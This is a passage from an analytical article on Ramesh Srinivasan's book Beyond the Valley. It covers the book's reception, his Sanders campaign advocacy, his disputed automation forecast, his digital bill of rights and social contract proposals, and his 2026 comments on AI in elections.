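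He also referred Roell to the practical proposals in his articles for *Wired*, the *Los Angeles Times* and, soon, the *Guardian*. It isn't clear whether he meant that the articles condensed the book or went beyond it. His proposal for a digital bill of rights suggests some of each. In an article on the website Thrive Global in the week of publication, Srinivasan said that the book argues for such a bill, but he did not list any rights. Most of the constructive part of the article is about Ushahidi, a Kenyan non-profit platform that began after the disputed election of 2007. The government had shut down local television, and Kenyans used Ushahidi to send in text messages, emails and photographs, which appeared as reports on a shared map. People have since used it after the Haitian earthquake of 2010 and during the Syrian civil war, and they can run it on their own servers.

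Ushahidi is an excellent example of a useful tool from outside Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show what a bill of rights should contain, because nobody needed a new right to build it. PBS SoCal's *Beyond Silicon Valley* (2020), from an interview a year later, has a more detailed list, which includes limits on facial recognition and changes to the American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

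Srinivasan's colleague Daniel Snelson, who teaches English at UCLA, offered another defence that is compatible with Schneider's phrase about imagination. He told Li that people tend to presume the internet could not be otherwise, and that the book makes great arguments for imagining it differently. If the first task is to persuade readers that there is a choice, an existing phone network may persuade them more than a draft law would. Schneider seems to partly agree, since he ends by saying that the book can help people begin to see a future beyond the Valley.

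### Publicity, listings and endorsements

The book reached many people who would never see *Times Higher Education*. The national radio programme *1A* discussed it on the day of publication, and WFAE (2019), a public radio station in North Carolina, posted an extract about online manipulation that leads into a question about what American citizens can do. *The American Scholar* printed another extract, about two cases of criminal-justice technology going wrong. Both outlets chose the sort of material that Schneider thought readers already knew, and editors may have liked it because it was familiar. The radio extract gives little sign that the book also covers Oaxaca.

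According to Ramesh Srinivasan's website, UCLA announced that *Beyond the Valley* had made "Forbes' Top 10 Tech Books of 2019". Peter High, a *Forbes* columnist who advises technology executives and runs the consultancy Metis Strategy, chose the books himself. In Metis Strategy's *Top Ten Technology Books Of 2019*, he says he found them "particularly insightful", and they include one by the president of Microsoft. High also interviewed Srinivasan in December 2019. The summary of their podcast conversation focuses on how people in Kenya and Mexico do more with less, a lesson executives could apply without giving users more power. getAbstract, a company that sells book summaries to busy readers, gave the book a rating of 8 and the label "Concrete Examples". Ordinary readers were less enthusiastic, giving it an average of about 3.5 out of 5 across 61 ratings on Goodreads.

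The printed endorsements come from Fox, the broadcaster Van Jones, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, Patrisse Cullors, who co-founded the Black Lives Matter Global Network, and the environmental writer Bill McKibben. The bookseller Powell's prints three of these endorsements under the heading "Review". Fox himself appears in the book. Srinivasan, who shares many of O'Neil's views, recommended her *Weapons of Math Destruction* to Roell. Fox and McKibben both single out the reporting from poorer countries, which the critics also considered the best part of the book.

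Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on digital culture, praised the book in a long Medium article in November 2019. He had written its foreword, and Srinivasan calls him a friend, so the article counts as an endorsement. It also makes the book sound angrier than Srinivasan himself. Rushkoff writes that technology companies are killing people and enslaving children "with full knowledge". Srinivasan told Roell that some people at Facebook do know about the harm, but that he hoped most were "just ignorant" and would try other ways of making money once they understood it. Much of his case for collaboration depends on that hope, because a company that already knows about the harm has little to learn from meeting the people it affects.

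## Policy advocacy, the Sanders campaign and the question of partisanship

On 10 November 2019, twelve days after *Beyond the Valley* was published, the left-wing podcast The Michael Brooks Show (2019) introduced Srinivasan as a surrogate for the presidential candidate Bernie Sanders, meaning someone who speaks in public on the candidate's behalf. In an interview with Emily Jacobi (2020), *Telling a Different Story about Technology, with Ramesh Srinivasan*, he described himself as "an informal advisor and a national surrogate". As an adviser he could disagree with Sanders in private, but as a surrogate his job was to defend him. Neither role means that he wrote Sanders's policies.

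Srinivasan acted as a surrogate for the Sanders campaign in CoinDesk's *Bernie Sanders Our Campaign Is About People Not Tech*, an article of 3 March 2020, using "we" and "our campaign" throughout. He opposed Libra, Facebook's planned digital currency, as a way for the company to gain power over financial markets, but said the campaign had no objection in principle to blockchain or virtual currencies. He also promised a national privacy law. Sanders left the race five weeks later. According to *Dr. Ramesh Srinivasan*, the biography on his website, Srinivasan also served on an innovation policy committee for Joe Biden.

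His other close political link is to Ro Khanna, the Democratic congressman for part of Silicon Valley, who co-chaired Sanders's 2020 campaign. Srinivasan has advised Khanna informally, and Khanna has cited his work. In *Facebook's and Google's Breaches Show It's Time* (2018), Khanna called for an "Internet Bill of Rights", a year before Srinivasan began promoting a digital bill of rights, and complained that hearings had exposed how little senators knew about the internet. Khanna has since been a guest on Srinivasan's podcast, *Utopias*, as has Ana Kasparian of The Young Turks, the left-wing news programme on which Srinivasan regularly appears.

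### Will half of all jobs disappear?

Srinivasan's boldest forecast is in the *Los Angeles Times* article *Automation is likely to eliminate nearly half our jobs* (2019), published on the same day as the book. According to the headline, the losses are likely within 25 years. The newspaper's link to the article has 40 percent instead of "nearly half", probably from an earlier headline. Srinivasan gives only one figure in the text, which a discussion forum reposted as *The U.S. Is Unprepared for Workforce Automation*. He writes that "a recent study from Oxford University" estimated that up to 47 percent of jobs in developed nations will vanish within those 25 years.

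This is almost certainly a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. A 2019 commentary in the Taipei Times gives the usual version of their result, that machines could replace 47 percent of jobs in the United States within "a decade or two". Frey and Osborne estimated how many Americans worked in occupations that computers might be able to take over. They did not predict how many of those jobs would go, since that also depends on wages, regulation and whether employers want the machines. Srinivasan applied the result to the developed world instead of the United States, used "will" instead of "could", described a six-year-old paper as recent, and gave a deadline some years later.

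Economists and others had disputed such forecasts well before Srinivasan used the 47 percent figure. Ryan Avent, who wrote *The Wealth of Humans*, doubted in a Social Europe interview of the same title that the 47 percent forecast would come true, because workers whose tasks are taken over by a machine often move on to other tasks in the same job. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence will disrupt the future of work* puts the share of American workers at high risk over 20 years at 14 to 54 percent, depending on the study. Srinivasan chose a number near the top of that range and didn't mention the range.

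The objections came from several political directions. The pro-labour commentary in the *Taipei Times* objects that forecasts of a jobless future suit corporations and leave workers and unions out of the conversation. On the right, Oren Cass of the Manhattan Institute had argued in the *Los Angeles Times* ten months earlier, in *If the robots are coming for your jobs, it's to help you* (2018), that technology could bring broad prosperity if the country made workers' productivity its priority. The California Future of Work Commission (2019) received an industry view in the same month as Srinivasan's article, in slides apparently by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist. The slides cite research by James Bessen, who found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census.

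Bessen's finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because an occupation can lose nine-tenths of its workers and still be on the list, and the count covers a period before machines could write or program. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI to change the value of human expertise and not simply eliminate jobs, but they also consider a scenario in which human labour becomes obsolete. Srinivasan's 25 years run until 2044, so he may still be right. However, the paper he relied on did not forecast what he said it did, and he does not seem to have corrected or defended the figure.

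The number of jobs lost affects which of his remedies matter. If machines mostly change what people do at work, employees can still bargain over the changes, but a stronger voice at work would not help people who lost their jobs if half of all jobs disappeared.

### What the article asks for

Worker councils are the most practical remedy in the article. Srinivasan describes Swedish miners who now control machinery by joystick from a safe room above ground and have kept their wages and benefits. He credits employer-funded councils that sit on company supervisory boards. This conflates works councils with employee seats on supervisory boards, which are separate institutions in Germany. Neither quite matches the Swedish system, in which workers mostly act through their unions. Still, all of these arrangements exist in law, so an American legislature could copy one.

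He also asks readers to imagine that Facebook paid its users for their data, and gives its 2018 revenue as $55.8 billion. Facebook had about 2.3 billion monthly users at the end of that year, so paying out all of that revenue would have given each user about $24, too little to make up for losing a job.

Srinivasan suggests that "the companies responsible for eliminating jobs" could partly fund a basic income. He does not say how large the payment should be or how a government would identify those companies. A shop that installs self-service tills may keep all its staff while a competitor without the tills goes bankrupt, and it isn't obvious which should pay.

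Another of his economic remedies is the platform co-op, an online business owned by its workers or users, such as Fairmondo, a German marketplace owned by its sellers. He writes that platform co-ops already bring in more than $2.36 trillion worldwide, which would be 42 times Facebook's revenue. That figure probably covers cooperatives of every kind, including farmers' groups, banks and insurers. It badly overstates the size of platform co-ops, which are a small experiment.

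The article ends with a call for a "digital bill of rights", including a commitment to technologies that serve "the greater good", which is too vague to enforce against a company in court. Schneider's complaint that Srinivasan's proposals lack sophistication mostly holds for the article, though the worker councils are a partial exception.

### From a slogan to a privacy law

Srinivasan returned to the idea three months later in The Guardian's *Americans need a 'digital bill of rights'* (2020). He argued that privacy is about having power over one's own life, and that people need protection from manipulative software as well as surveillance. He told Jacobi that the article was also about who pays for the internet and who profits. The public funded the internet's beginnings, including the first ARPANET node at UCLA, and private companies later took the gains.

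The promises he made to CoinDesk that March are easier to turn into law. A federal law would require companies to tell people what data they hold about them. It would also let people move their data from one platform to another and stop companies from combining public sources into detailed profiles without their knowledge. European law had already given people the first two rights in 2018, so they were clearly workable. The rule on profiles would go further than California's privacy law, which lets people find out what companies collect and stop them from selling it.

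Much was still missing from the proposed bill of rights. The Californian law covers companies with revenue above $25 million or data on at least 50,000 people, but Srinivasan did not say whether the campaign wanted an equivalent. Asked what form the bill would take, he said it "may be an independent proposal or a policy". That is vague even for a primary campaign, although he could fairly have replied that a surrogate doesn't write legislation. In June 2020, after Sanders had withdrawn, Srinivasan and Rene Bermudez argued for the bill again in a CNN article, which UCLA (2020) presented as especially relevant to that year's election.

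Sanders's own plans had the detail that Srinivasan's lacked. CoinDesk quotes one that would make every publicly traded company, and any other with at least $100 million on its balance sheet, give workers 2 percent of its stock each year until they owned 20 percent. Critics can check and dispute those numbers. But the plan would not do what *Beyond the Valley* asks for, because after ten years Facebook's employees would own a fifth of the company and its users would own none of it.

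### A new social contract

In 2017, Srinivasan told Lovink that technology companies needed a "social contract" with the public. *A new social contract for technology* (Srinivasan and Ghosh, 2022), published in *Policy & Internet*, develops the idea and defines the contract as a set of principles that technology corporations and states must follow. Dipayan Ghosh had worked on privacy policy at Facebook and advised the Obama White House.

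The philosophers Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau used the idea of a social contract to explain why people should accept the authority of a state. Srinivasan and Ghosh extend the idea to companies because companies now govern much of life online. The comparison is weak on enforcement, because the contract in the older theories creates an authority that can enforce it, while a company that breaks the new one will stop only if a state forces it to. Most of their proposals are therefore ordinary regulation in practice.

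This is welcome, since they are most specific about regulation. Companies would by default need people's agreement to collect their data, and would have to explain how their algorithms work. Governments would enforce competition law and regulate some firms the way they regulate utilities. The paper also supports payment for data, a basic income and digital cooperatives. This list is the fullest of the three and makes clear who would have to act.

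Some of the items conflict, though. Srinivasan and Ghosh want the law to treat data as part of a person's agency and dignity, not merely as property, yet paying people for data treats it as something they can sell. The proposals on monopolies raise a similar difficulty. Sanders promised to break up the largest companies. According to UCLA, Srinivasan later discussed with Andrew Yang, another former presidential candidate, regulating them as public utilities. Governments usually regulate a utility because they accept that one supplier will dominate, while a break-up is meant to end that dominance. A government could do both by separating Amazon's retail and cloud businesses and regulating each, but it would have to decide which firms get which treatment.

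No scholar seems to have published a reply to the paper, so nobody has tested these points in print.

### Is it partisan?

*Democratize the Internet* (2019), an interview in Jacobin, shows how the socialist left received Srinivasan. The introduction reported that Google had fired four workers who, the magazine said, were trying to organise a union, and that Sanders had promised to break the company up. Jacobin praised *Beyond the Valley* for the "fierce politics" behind its "anodyne title", and contrasted Srinivasan with a Democratic establishment that it accused of appeasing technology companies. Peter High had recommended the same book to business executives, so readers could evidently miss or ignore its politics.

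No reviewer of the book seems to have held Srinivasan's role in the Sanders campaign against him, and the people who disputed forecasts of mass unemployment were not writing about him. The closest thing to a partisan reaction came on a forum that reposted his automation article, where one reader took the basic income for Andrew Yang's idea and called it "another reason not to vote Democrat". The repost also opens, under Srinivasan's name, with several paragraphs calling socialism the only rational system for an automated economy. These appear to be by the person who posted it, who makes the same argument in the comments, so quoting the paragraphs as Srinivasan's would make him seem more radical than he is.

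Srinivasan's campaign work overlapped with his own writing. In the *Los Angeles Times* article he wrote that three people own more than the poorer half of the country, and he made nearly the same point to CoinDesk on behalf of the campaign. Another figure in the article appears to be a Sanders line that he got wrong. Sanders often said that the top tenth of 1 percent *owns* almost as much as the bottom 90 percent, but Srinivasan wrote that it "earns" nearly as much, which is far from true. An error like this weakens his case more than his support for a candidate does.

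Srinivasan came closest to answering a charge of partisanship when he told Jacobi that criticism of the technology companies is "not just a socialist or progressive kind of approach", because even a capitalist economy is supposed to give consumers a choice. He and Ghosh likewise describe public concern about the companies as "nonpartisan". That is a fair description of the complaint, since a conservative can dislike having a company build a secret profile of her as much as anyone else.

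In the same interview, Srinivasan praised strikes, spoke of an economy run on cooperatives and worker power, and recommended Progressive International, a left-wing network. Someone who shares his worry about Facebook could reasonably prefer more competition to any of these remedies. The privacy rights he described to CoinDesk have the best chance of support across parties, since they don't depend on a view about who should own companies.

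### In the press in 2026

Journalists still ask Srinivasan about technology and elections. In October 2026 the *Los Angeles Times* interviewed him about campaigns paying influencers to take sides on Proposition 40, a Californian ballot measure to tax billionaires. According to UCLA's *California's billionaire tax battle heats up as paid influencers target voters*, he warned that personalised feeds, AI and targeted messages can show voters such different information that they struggle to reach a shared understanding of an issue. The following month, the news site CalMatters spoke to him about AI-generated political messages and their possible role in the 2028 elections. UCLA's *How AI is reshaping California election advertising* reports that he called for more oversight of social media and AI companies, particularly of how they collect personal data and use it to target voters.

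UCLA introduces him in both summaries as a professor of information studies and mentions neither Sanders nor Khanna. The summaries are only a few sentences long, so they are poor evidence of what the two outlets told their readers. His own website and UCLA's faculty page both list the Sanders role. That role is more relevant to the Proposition 40 story than to the other, because Sanders proposed a national wealth tax during the campaign Srinivasan spoke for. But the comments UCLA reports are about feeds and targeting, and apply equally to influencers on either side of the tax.
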